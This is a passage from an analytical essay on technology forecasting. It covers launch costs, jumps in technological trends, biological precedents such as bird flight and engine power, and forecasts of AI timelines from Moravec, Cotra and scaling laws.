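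Most of that error came from overestimating the number of flights. Shuttle planners had assumed up to 60 a year, with two weeks of work between one landing and the next launch. The fastest turnaround took 54 days, because technicians had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines. The Shuttle averaged about four and a half flights a year, while NASA kept paying its workforce. If a programme has fixed costs of $4 billion a year, each flight's share is $67 million at 60 flights a year and nearly $900 million at four and a half.

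Rockets that flew only once did not get much cheaper between 1970 and 2000. Jones put the average price of reaching low orbit in those years at about $18,500 a kilogram, with no clear trend. Anyone who extended that record would have expected a similar price in 2018. By then SpaceX was advertising its Falcon 9 rocket at $62 million for up to 22.8 tonnes, or $2,720 a kilogram, so the forecast would have been almost seven times too high.

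Most of this fall came before reusable boosters, which usually get the credit. In 2013, two years before it first landed a booster, SpaceX offered to launch 13.2 tonnes for $56.5 million, or about $4,300 a kilogram. It had kept costs down by making most parts itself and using nine copies of one simple engine. In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate that a traditional government programme would have spent about $4 billion developing the Falcon 9. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, so the model was off by a factor of thirteen, even though it was based on decades of earlier rockets.

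Forecasts about reusable rockets were wrong in both directions. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leading seller of commercial launches, dismissed launches at $15 million or less as a dream. SpaceX has since flown individual boosters more than 30 times, and one of its managers said in 2020 that a launch cost the company about $28 million. But SpaceX passed little of the saving on to customers. The Falcon 9's list price was about $70 million in 2025, close to the 2013 price after inflation. The rocket carries about 17.5 tonnes when it saves enough fuel to land, so a full load cost about $4,000 a kilogram. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2022 that the company's much larger Starship would cost less than $10 million a flight within two or three years. By the end of 2025 Starship had not put a customer's satellite into orbit.

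### Uneven progress in components

Aircraft and rockets are famous cases, and people choose famous cases partly because they are surprising. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) instead looked for uneven progress in 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the best 1 per cent of each year's products exceeded, and tracked the highest such level so far. They counted a substantial advance when that highest level rose by more than about 26 per cent between one year with enough data and the next.

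A detailed examination of 29 capabilities found 63 episodes of substantial advance, of which 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single observed year. Across all three-year periods that began with an advance and had complete data, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. If progress had been even, it would have accounted for a third.

The figures may exaggerate how sudden progress was. A record can only rise or stay the same, so the method turns slightly uneven progress into steps. Choosing periods that begin with a large gain also guarantees a large first share. Rare events seldom fall in consecutive years, whatever causes them. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 11 per cent of the years studied. If advances fell at random at that rate, about 89 per cent of episodes would last one year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that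 they have not yet compared their results with models of smooth progress or of rare events.

Their attempt to predict the advances is more informative. They trained two models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The simpler model used four measurements of each capability's own history, and the larger one added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, such as the number of products on sale and each manufacturer's share. The larger model ranked the candidates worse in 15 of the 19 test years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at between 20 and 30 per cent, one followed only 10.7 per cent of the time.

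Even the simple model predicted poorly. Its Brier score was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger one (lower is better). A forecaster who gave every capability an 11 per cent chance every year would have scored 0.0975, though the exact percentage could be known only in hindsight. These are ordinary commercial parts with up to two decades of records, yet neither model could usefully predict which would improve next. Prices and sales figures might have helped, but the catalogues did not include them.

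All of this is consistent with the smooth long-run trends economists find in costs. Suppose a component improves by 50 per cent in one year out of nine, at random, and stays the same in the others. It improves by about 4.6 per cent a year on average, but never by that amount in a single year. Over 36 years a forecaster can expect four jumps, give or take two, so the long-run rate is easier to predict than the timing of the jumps.

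Combining components smooths the trend further. If a machine depends equally on 100 such parts and they jump independently, about 11 will jump each year, give or take three, so the machine will improve by about 3 to 6 per cent in most years. The National Research Council notes that most technologies also pass through a series of S-curves, each of which eventually levels off. Over a long period, the series can look like one steady climb if each new curve starts in time, but the next curve for airliner speed did not.

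### Jumps worth a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has gained 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred large.

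*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or erratic data, in which almost any new point can look like a jump. The researchers judged that ten events had produced a large jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The paper describes all ten but does not say how often a new kind of machine was responsible. The last column of the table gives a rough answer.

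| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Size |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable in place of ships |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Size |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Cable in place of ships |
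| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 | Size and range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load | 351 | Aircraft in place of ships |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Size and a slimmer design |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Power for its weight | About 7,000 | Fission in place of chemistry |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | About 500 | Rocket in place of aircraft |
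| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | Material |

Of the ten jumps, only the atomic bomb used a principle that no earlier machine had used. Four others (the two telegraph cables, the flight and the missile) used a principle that already worked elsewhere to cross the Atlantic. A new principle therefore accounts for one jump, or five if "new" is defined loosely enough to include those four. The remaining five came from familiar kinds of structure, machine or material.

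This is strong evidence that extensions of existing technologies can jump far ahead of their trends. It can't show that they do so more often than wholly new technologies, because a machine with a new function has no earlier record to compare it with and so could never appear in the table. The researchers also picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps. They found a large, clear jump in 12 of the 38 trends, and treat that share as an upper limit for technology in general.

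Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps by watching the right figures. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic speed record, and when their range was long enough to make the crossing, the whole gain appeared in the record at once. Similarly, a missile that coasts unpowered across an ocean has to travel at thousands of kilometres an hour, so anyone who saw the range of rockets growing could have predicted a leap in speed.

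The size of a jump also depends on the trend the forecaster assumed. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that allows for this.

The ship was also a commercial failure that never filled its holds. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as size, and the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) thinks that many giant ships and buildings appeared mainly because somebody wanted one and could pay for it. Forecasters are therefore less likely to be surprised by how useful the next ship is than by how big it is.

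### Whether a technology will last

A forecaster can avoid jumps and stalls by predicting only that people will still be using a technology at some later date. The usual argument for such forecasts is the Lindy effect, which the writer Nassim Taleb popularised in *Antifragile* (2012). The idea is that for things that don't wear out, such as ideas, books and kinds of machine, the expected remaining life grows with age.

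The effect follows if lifetimes have a particular distribution, in which the share of technologies that survive to age t falls as a power of t:

share surviving to age t = (t₀ ÷ t)^α

expected remaining life at age t = t ÷ (α − 1)

Here t₀ is the youngest age considered, and α, which must be greater than 1, sets how quickly technologies disappear. If α is 2, a technology that has lasted 40 years will last another 40 on average. A few very long-lived technologies raise that average, though, and half of all 40-year-old technologies would disappear within about 17 years. Weak technologies tend to vanish early, so one that has lasted a long time is more likely to be durable, even though age itself doesn't make it stronger.

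When Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, ordinary jet airliners had been in service for 24 years. A forecaster using the Lindy effect would have correctly predicted that ordinary jets would outlast Concorde, but could not have used it to predict how fast, large or cheap airliners would be, which a manufacturer needed to know.

Age does little to protect a technology from a rival that does the same job better, because the technology has only outlasted weaker rivals. Photographic film was more than a century old when digital cameras replaced it in most uses within about a decade. The National Research Council gives the example of video cassettes, which went from being used nine times as much as DVDs to a ninth as much in less than five years. Long past use also doesn't predict long future use for individual machines, which wear out, or for technologies that governments ban, such as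 leaded petrol.

Forecasts that a technology will stay in use are hard to test because "in use" is vague. Some photographers still buy film and some people still sail for pleasure, so a forecast that a technology will survive somewhere is nearly impossible to refute. A stricter forecast would have to include a market share.

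## What can be predicted from machines that outdid animals?

Forecasters who have no past trend to extend can sometimes look to an animal that already does what the machine would do. Birds flew before people did, and whales dived before submarines did. People draw three conclusions from such a biological precedent: that the machine is possible, that it will arrive at about the time its parts match the animal's, and that it will later outdo the animal by a wide margin. Powered flight is the usual example, and it supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

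### What a bird proves

A bird proves that an object heavier than air can fly, but not that a much heavier one can. When Newcomb argued against flying machines, he took the heaviest living birds as a sign that nature had reached a limit. In 1975 the American palaeontologist Douglas Lawson named *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile with a wingspan of about ten metres. Many estimates put its weight at 200 to 250 kilograms, nearly twenty times that of a large albatross. Newcomb could not have known about it, but he still had no good reason to think that living species had reached the limit. Like Drexler's calculations, an animal gives a lower bound on what is possible but not an upper bound.

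The lack of an animal precedent doesn't show that a machine won't work. No animal rolls along on wheels, probably because blood vessels and nerves can't cross a joint that keeps turning, yet people have used carts for thousands of years.

Although people had watched birds fly for thousands of years, most engineers still doubted that they could build a flying machine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, changed some minds with models. His unpiloted, engine-driven Aerodrome No. 5 flew about a kilometre in 90 seconds in 1896, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says that Langley's model flights proved to the Wright brothers that "the thing could be done". A model is better evidence than a bird because somebody has already made it from materials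 that a builder can buy.

### Engines and bird muscle

The claim about dates is bolder. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses flight to argue about when artificial intelligence would arrive, but its historical argument can be judged separately. It imagines two people discussing flying machines in the late nineteenth century. The optimist says the main obstacle is engine weight, and that once an engine produces as much power per kilogram as a bird's muscles, inventors should need only a few more years to work out the details.

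The sceptic replies that nobody knows whether power is the main obstacle. Birds flap, while the proposed machines have fixed wings and propellers. Nobody understands how they soar for hours without flapping, or how they keep their balance. Evolution needed an enormous number of generations to produce birds, so engineers may need a very long time too.

Kokotajlo thinks the optimist was right. He guessed that power per kilogram was the key measure, looked up the figure for the Wright brothers' engine and found that it was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines. In these figures, power per kilogram rises over the years and reaches the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight.

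The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures divide an engine's power by the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engine look worse than it was. The figure for muscle comes from one bird species.

These gaps matter less than they seem to, because engines were improving so fast. Gottlieb Daimler's 1885 petrol engine produced roughly 10 watts per kilogram. The Wrights' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed 140 to 180 pounds (Hobbs, *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, 1971), which is 110 to 140 watts per kilogram. Power per kilogram had therefore doubled about every five years. If the true figure for bird muscle were twice the one Kokotajlo used, engines would have matched muscle only about five years later.

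Whether we compare engines with birds in steady flight or at takeoff makes a bigger difference. A bird's flight muscles produce very roughly 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight, but biologists have measured nearly 400 in quail during takeoff. Petrol engines reached the lower figure by about 1901 and, with one exception, did not reach the higher one until about 1906. Even so, both dates are within three years of the Wrights' first flight.

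### Why a complicated bird is weak evidence

Kokotajlo's main point is that the sceptic can't infer from a bird's intricacy that a crude machine couldn't fly. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient bodies even when a simpler design would work, because a small saving in food or weight helps an animal survive. A bird would therefore look just as intricate whether or not a crude machine could fly.

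The argument can be put in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the task is easy ÷ chance of the evidence if the task is hard)

Suppose a forecaster in 1895 thinks flight is equally likely to prove easy or hard. If birds would be complicated 99 per cent of the time if flight were easy, and always if it were hard, the forecaster learns almost nothing from their complexity, which lowers the odds that flight is easy only from 1:1 to 0.99:1.

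This removes an argument for pessimism but doesn't provide one for optimism. Kokotajlo also explains that a sceptic could make a better argument by naming a particular feature of the animal, then showing that the machine needs it too and that engineers won't find it soon after they solve the main problem. Flapping fails this test because aeroplanes don't need it. They do need balance, since a machine that can't keep its balance will crash. Whether engineers would find it soon after solving the main problem depends on how hard balance was to achieve, and the events of 1903 are the best evidence on that.

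### The better engine that crashed

Langley's full-sized Aerodrome had a much better engine than the Wrights' machine. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt the engine until it produced about 52 horsepower. Google Arts & Culture gives its weight as 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio in the world until 1906. The Wrights' engine weighed 12 to 15 pounds per horsepower, so Langley's produced five or six times as much power for its weight. The comparison is approximate because, as Hobbs warns, some of the Wrights' recorded weights include accessories and others don't. Each aircraft weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot.

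The Aerodrome fell into the Potomac River with Manly aboard on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later the Wrights made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

Langley's team blamed the catapult for the failures, and Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* also says that the aircraft caught on its launcher both times. The National Air and Space Museum text reproduced in *Langley Aerodrome A* attributes the failures to the design. Langley had simply enlarged his successful models, whose structure, aerodynamics and controls did not suit a machine big enough to carry a person.

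Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* reports that Langley's successor, Charles Walcott, planned to rebuild the aircraft in 1914 to find out which explanation was right. The test was a poor one because Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over their patent, carried it out and altered the wings and their supports first. According to *A Quick Comparison*, the Aerodrome still could not stay up for more than five seconds on 35 horsepower.

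The Wrights had worked in the opposite order. They thought control was the basic problem and learned it on gliders before they needed an engine. In a September 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright said that builders had already made motors weighing only nine pounds per horsepower. The brothers began designing their own engine shortly before Christmas 1902, and they and one mechanic had it running within about two months.

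On this evidence, an engine as good as bird muscle was not enough. The British-based inventor Hiram Maxim had shown the same in 1894. His steam-driven machine had about 360 horsepower and weighed some 3.6 tonnes, giving it nearly three times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights' aircraft. It briefly rose and broke the rails meant to hold it down, but Maxim had no good way to steer it in the air.

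### Who and when

Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment decided who flew first, but not in which decade. Two bicycle makers built their engine in two months, which supports his view. They could draw on car makers' experience with cylinders, ignition and cooling, and on a good local foundry. Nobody could have built such an engine that quickly in 1880.

The Wrights' propellers show how engine progress could make up for a lack of insight. In level flight,

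engine power needed = thrust × speed ÷ propeller efficiency

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says that the Wrights' propellers produced 90 pounds of thrust (400 newtons) at 66 per cent efficiency. At an airspeed of about 14 metres a second, the aircraft needed roughly 8.5 kilowatts (11 horsepower), which their engine could just supply. Nineteenth-century European propellers were only 40 to 50 per cent efficient. At 45 per cent, the same aircraft would have needed nearly 17 horsepower and probably could not have flown. But engines were improving fast enough to close that gap in about three years, so a less skilful designer could have waited for a more powerful one.

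In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in an awkward machine with a 50-horsepower engine. It had four or five times the Wrights' power for its weight and much worse controls. Without the Wrights, powered flight would probably have come a few years later than it did. Santos-Dumont's flight is imperfect evidence for this, because European inventors had read accounts of the Wrights' gliders.

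The reply also holds regardless of which flight one counts. Maxim's machine left the ground in 1894, Langley's model flew in 1896, and the Wrights' aircraft carried a person in 1903. According to NASA's *powered aircraft*, the Wrights did not solve all the problems of their design until 1905. All these dates fall within about ten years of parity, whichever figure for muscle a forecaster uses.

Stronger engines made up for inefficient wings and propellers, but pilots still needed a way to control the aircraft. Kokotajlo suggests that with engines a hundred times stronger, anyone could fly a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low. The low weight would not steady it, because the rotors tilt with the craft and keep pushing in the wrong direction. Robert Goddard made a similar mistake in 1926, when he put the engine of his first liquid-fuel rocket above its tanks. Small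 drones with several rotors became easy to fly only when cheap sensors and computers could correct their balance many times a second.

Strictly speaking, powered flight never required an engine to match a bird's power for its weight. In June 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel. He produced around 250 watts, and he and the aircraft together weighed about 100 kilograms. The flight therefore took about 2.5 watts per kilogram, a tenth of what the Wrights' machine needed. Kokotajlo puts the peak power of human muscle, for its weight, at about a tenth of a bird's.

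The flight doesn't refute his account of the date, because the aircraft depended on carbon fibre and thin plastic film, which nobody had in 1903. It does show that parity with muscle has no special physical meaning for an aircraft. A designer can make up for a weaker engine with lighter materials and longer wings, or for inefficient wings with a stronger engine. The parity date roughly marks when engines and airframes together became good enough for flight.

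### Choosing the measure afterwards

A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose power per kilogram without hindsight. Some inventors did. Langley put most of his effort into the engine, and Maxim also thought a light motor was the main thing missing. But Newcomb thought a new metal or a new force was missing, and the Wrights thought it was control.

Choosing a measure with hindsight can make a coincidence look like a law. Suppose inventors could have named five plausible measures, and machines matched birds on each at a random date within a century. For a single measure chosen in advance, the chance that this date falls within five years of the first flight is 10 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five dates does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

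Kokotajlo deserves some credit for guessing the measure before he looked up any engines. But when he guessed, it was already common knowledge that aeroplanes need light engines. He calls the precedent weak evidence, and that seems right.

Fusion power shows that beating nature on the obvious measure may not be enough to make a technology useful. The natural precedent is the Sun, which is not alive, and the obvious measure is temperature. The Sun's centre is at about 15 million degrees. By 1978 physicists had heated gas to several times that temperature, but no commercial fusion plant exists in 2026. The Sun's centre releases only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, and the Sun shines brightly because it is enormous. A power station that only matched the temperature and density of the Sun's centre would therefore be useless.

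### The albatross, the jumbo jet and the solar aircraft

The third conclusion, that machines will far outdo the animal, is true of flight on several measures. The fastest flapping flight that biologists have reliably measured is a common swift's, at about 112 km/h. Aircraft passed that speed in 1911, and the 1976 record is more than thirty times as high. The largest aircraft have taken off at more than two thousand times the weight of *Quetzalcoatlus*.

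The answer is less clear for energy efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is the flier's mass times the distance it covers, divided by the energy it uses, so a score of 1 means that one joule moves one kilogram one metre. The second is distance divided by energy, regardless of mass.

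"Evolution mostly won" the comparison, according to the announcement in *Flights of wonder*. In the first version, a wandering albatross did about two to eight times better than a Boeing 747 on the measure that includes mass. On distance alone, a monarch butterfly went at least 3,000 times as far as the best machine on the same energy.

In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unpiloted aircraft with solar panels on its wings. This reversed the result on the first measure, because the Zephyr scored about fifty times as much as the albatross. The table gives middle estimates for some of the entries and includes a second score for the Zephyr that counts its energy differently.

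| Flier | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| P-51 Mustang fighter | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Zephyr S, one battery charge for the whole flight | 112 | 1,490 |
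| Zephyr S, one battery charge a night | 1.8 | 24 |

The Zephyr's high score depends on leaving out the sunlight that, according to Airbus, drives its motors by day and charges its batteries for the night. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) multiplies 24 kilograms of batteries by the energy each kilogram can store, giving about 37,600 kilojoules. It then divides the length of a 56,000-kilometre flight by that figure, as though the aircraft had flown the whole way on a single charge.

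The calculation also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the length of the Zephyr S's maiden flight in 2018, as The Engineer's *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight* reported. The US Army statement that AI Impacts quotes for the 2022 flight gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the batteries supplied one full charge each night, the score falls from 112 to 1.8, level with the albatross. If the motors used as much energy by day as by night, it falls to about 0.9, not far above the 747.

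AI Impacts had a reason to leave out the sunlight, since it had also left out the wind energy that the albatross uses. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average speed of 12 metres a second by the 0.05 kilojoules of food energy it burns each second. The albatross gets much of its propulsion from the wind. According to MIT News, it can travel nearly 500 miles in a day with only an occasional flap. The 747 gets all its propulsion from fuel, so the first version of the comparison was effectively between a glider and a powered aircraft.

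A score that counts only the energy a flier carries has no sensible upper limit. In 2003 a sailplane flew more than 3,000 kilometres over the Andes in one day. It burned no fuel while soaring, so its score would be infinite if we ignored the launch and the energy the pilot used. A score that counts all the energy would have to include what the albatross gets from the wind, and none of these scores includes it.

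The two measures can also rank the same pair in opposite orders. A Mustang, a Second World War fighter aircraft, beats the butterfly by almost two to one on the measure that includes mass, but the butterfly flies about four million times as far on the same energy. The first result matters more for moving freight, and the second for designing a tiny sensor. A forecast in 1903 that machines would become "better than birds" would have been right, wrong or undecided, depending on which measure the forecaster meant.

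### Horses, whales and eyes

The table lists some other abilities in which machines have outdone living things, and some in which machines still trail. The last column gives a notable machine, which isn't always the latest.

| Ability | Living thing | When machines matched it | A notable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on land | Racehorse, about 70 km/h | 1830s, by locomotive | French train, 575 km/h in 2007 |
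| Depth of dive | Cuvier's beaked whale, 2,992 m | 1953, by crewed diving craft | *Trieste*, 10.9 km in 1960 |
| Gathering faint light | Human eye, pupil 7 mm wide | By 1609, by telescope | A 10.4-metre mirror, about two million times as much light |
| Capturing sunlight | Crop plants, often about 1 per cent | 1954, by a 6 per cent solar cell | Ordinary panels, over 20 per cent |
| Staying up on wings | Common swift, up to 10 months | Not yet | Zephyr, 67 days in 2025 |
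| Tracking a person by scent | Bloodhound | Not yet | Detectors for chosen chemicals |
| Building a full copy of itself | Bacterium, in as little as 20 minutes | Not yet | None |

Once machines matched an animal, they usually went far beyond it, but rarely on every measure. The *Trieste* reached the deepest part of the ocean but could barely move sideways. A naval submarine can stay under water for months but normally operates at only a few hundred metres, far above the deepest whale dives. Telescopes surpassed the eye, but until the nineteenth century somebody had to look through them. A solar panel captures more energy than a leaf, but it produces electricity, while the leaf stores its energy as sugar and also grows.

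None of these cases has as clear a date as flight does for when machines matched animals. Spectacle makers ground lenses for about three hundred years before anyone combined them into a telescope, and nothing about the eye explains the delay. How deep a diving craft could go depended on the strength of its hull, but a whale has no equivalent of a hull, and its lungs collapse harmlessly under pressure.

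Locomotives are a closer match, since horses and steam engines both pull loads. Richard Trevithick's locomotive hauled ten tons of iron along a Welsh tramway in 1804, but it was so heavy that it broke the rails. A Leeds colliery began running steam locomotives profitably in 1812, when the war with Napoleon had made horse fodder expensive. A forecaster who compared only the pulling power of engines and horses would have missed the effects of weak rails and fodder prices.

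### Are these cases a fair sample?

A list of machines that outdid animals can't show how often machines outdo animals. The selection effect is stronger than in Clarke's lists of inventions, because a machine must have succeeded to be included. Adding failures helps, but there is no natural list of animal abilities to draw them from. The table has four abilities that machines have matched and three that they haven't, and a few more rows about smell or self-repair would change the balance.

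One well-known success teaches very little about the rest. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often a parity date predicts an invention to within a decade, and considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After *n* randomly chosen cases with *s* successes, a standard formula gives

expected share = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Before any cases are examined, the estimated chance that this kind of prediction works is one half. One success in a randomly chosen case raises it to two-thirds. But if people talk about flight because the prediction worked there, its success was guaranteed and the estimate should stay at one half. Kokotajlo would like someone to investigate many cases in which engineers tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. He says flight would be much stronger evidence if it turned out to be typical.

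Such an investigation would have to start from a list made in advance, such as every animal ability that engineers were trying to reproduce in 1900. It would also need deadlines, since a list of abilities that machines lacked in 1900 would have included flight.

The count also depends on demand. Governments and airlines spent huge sums on making aircraft faster, but few customers want one that can stay up for ten months, as a swift can. Machines may therefore trail animals in some abilities because engineers have neglected them, not because they are difficult. However, customers have long wanted a machine that can replace tracking dogs, and police forces and armies still pay to breed, train and feed the animals. The lack of such a machine is therefore better evidence of difficulty than the swift's lead in endurance.

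## Has artificial intelligence progressed like an existing technology or a new one?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a biological precedent too. The human brain shows that a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can talk, plan and do mathematics, and several people have used it to estimate when computers would do the same. Other forecasters extrapolated from AI's own past progress instead, which makes sense only if AI counts as an existing technology.

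### An old method with new abilities

Judged by its working principle, AI extends an existing technology. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers run it on examples, measure its errors and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce them. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple network that learned from its errors, and the usual method for training larger ones became widely known in 1986. The transformer, the design behind most language models, dates from 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had almost the same design as GPT-2 (2019), but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Much of the progress came from applying more computing power to an existing method.

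AI is much newer in what it can do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of a text, yet the model could also translate, answer questions and add small numbers. Current models can attempt almost any task that a user describes in words, which no earlier machine could do. In 1996, for example, a program called EQP settled a question in algebra that had been open for more than sixty years, but it could only prove theorems.

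AI has progressed partly like an existing technology and partly like a new one. Forecasters could predict some measures of its performance from past figures, but those figures gave little warning of others.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known comparison of computers with the brain in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started from the retina because programmers had already written software that did similar work.

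1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's job takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much work for its size, matching it takes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.
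4. If computer prices kept falling at the same rate, cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

They did. In 2022 a $1,600 gaming graphics card could perform about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The third step was little more than a guess, and Moravec's estimate in 1988 had been ten times lower. But if computer speed doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years.

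Moravec did less well at predicting what the computers would do. In 1999 he expected robots to have roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when he had expected robots to be between mouse and monkey. He had some reason to expect a different order, because he had pointed out in 1988 that making a computer pass an intelligence test is easier than giving it a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

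### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated how fast a computer must run to match a brain, but a neural network also has to be trained, which takes far more computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when anyone could afford that training. She wanted to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method went roughly as follows.

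1. Take 10¹⁵ operations a second as a central estimate for the brain, and assume that a machine would need about ten times as many.
2. Estimate the total computation needed for training, using several comparisons, or anchors.
3. Reduce that total each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Estimate how much computation the largest project could buy each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
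5. For each anchor, find when the project could afford the training. Then combine the answers, giving more weight to the more plausible anchors.

One anchor was a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ in all. Another was the whole of evolution, at about 10⁴¹. A project whose computing budget doubled every year would need about 56 years to get from the first figure to the second, so the choice of anchor largely determines the date. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5 per cent of the weight and evolution 10 per cent. She gave 65 per cent to three anchors based on how much data neural networks need:

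training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

If the machine uses 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹⁵ examples of one second each, training it takes 10³¹ operations. If it has to work for 1,000 seconds before getting feedback on whether it succeeded, each example lasts that long and the total rises to 10³⁴.

Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI and partly because progress had surprised her.

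Nobody can score either median yet, but some of the inputs can be checked. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every eight months cuts the requirement to less than a hundredth, compared with a quarter if it halves every two and a half years.

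### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation intelligence requires isn't fixed, because it depends on what the designers know. He also argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much computation one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In his view, forecasters can't fix this by assuming that algorithms improve steadily, since a discovery such as the transformer can change the requirement abruptly.

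He also pointed to Moravec, who in 1988 expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's computing power in about 2002, but nobody knew how to make them think.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he used the anchors mainly to put a rough upper limit on the date. He argued that by the time people can afford to train a brain-sized network with present methods, they will probably have powerful AI, and that better methods would only bring it forward. Kokotajlo had already defended the comparison by analogy with engine power and flight. Karnofsky's reply is reasonable, but it removes most of the forecast's appeal, since "probably by 2050" is compatible with 2027.

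Later systems support Yudkowsky's point about resources. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it generates. At the speed of human speech, it would use about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, about 1/300 of Cotra's figure for the brain. But Meta trained it on about 15 trillion words and word parts, while a teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words.

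Yudkowsky's objection didn't help anyone choose a better date, though. Moravec and Cotra were also right that more computation would keep producing more capable machines, which many of their contemporaries doubted.

### Scaling laws

Forecasters who extended AI's own figures did best with training error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its error is the average of −ln(probability given to the word that actually came next). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a later version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

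error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words and word parts in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

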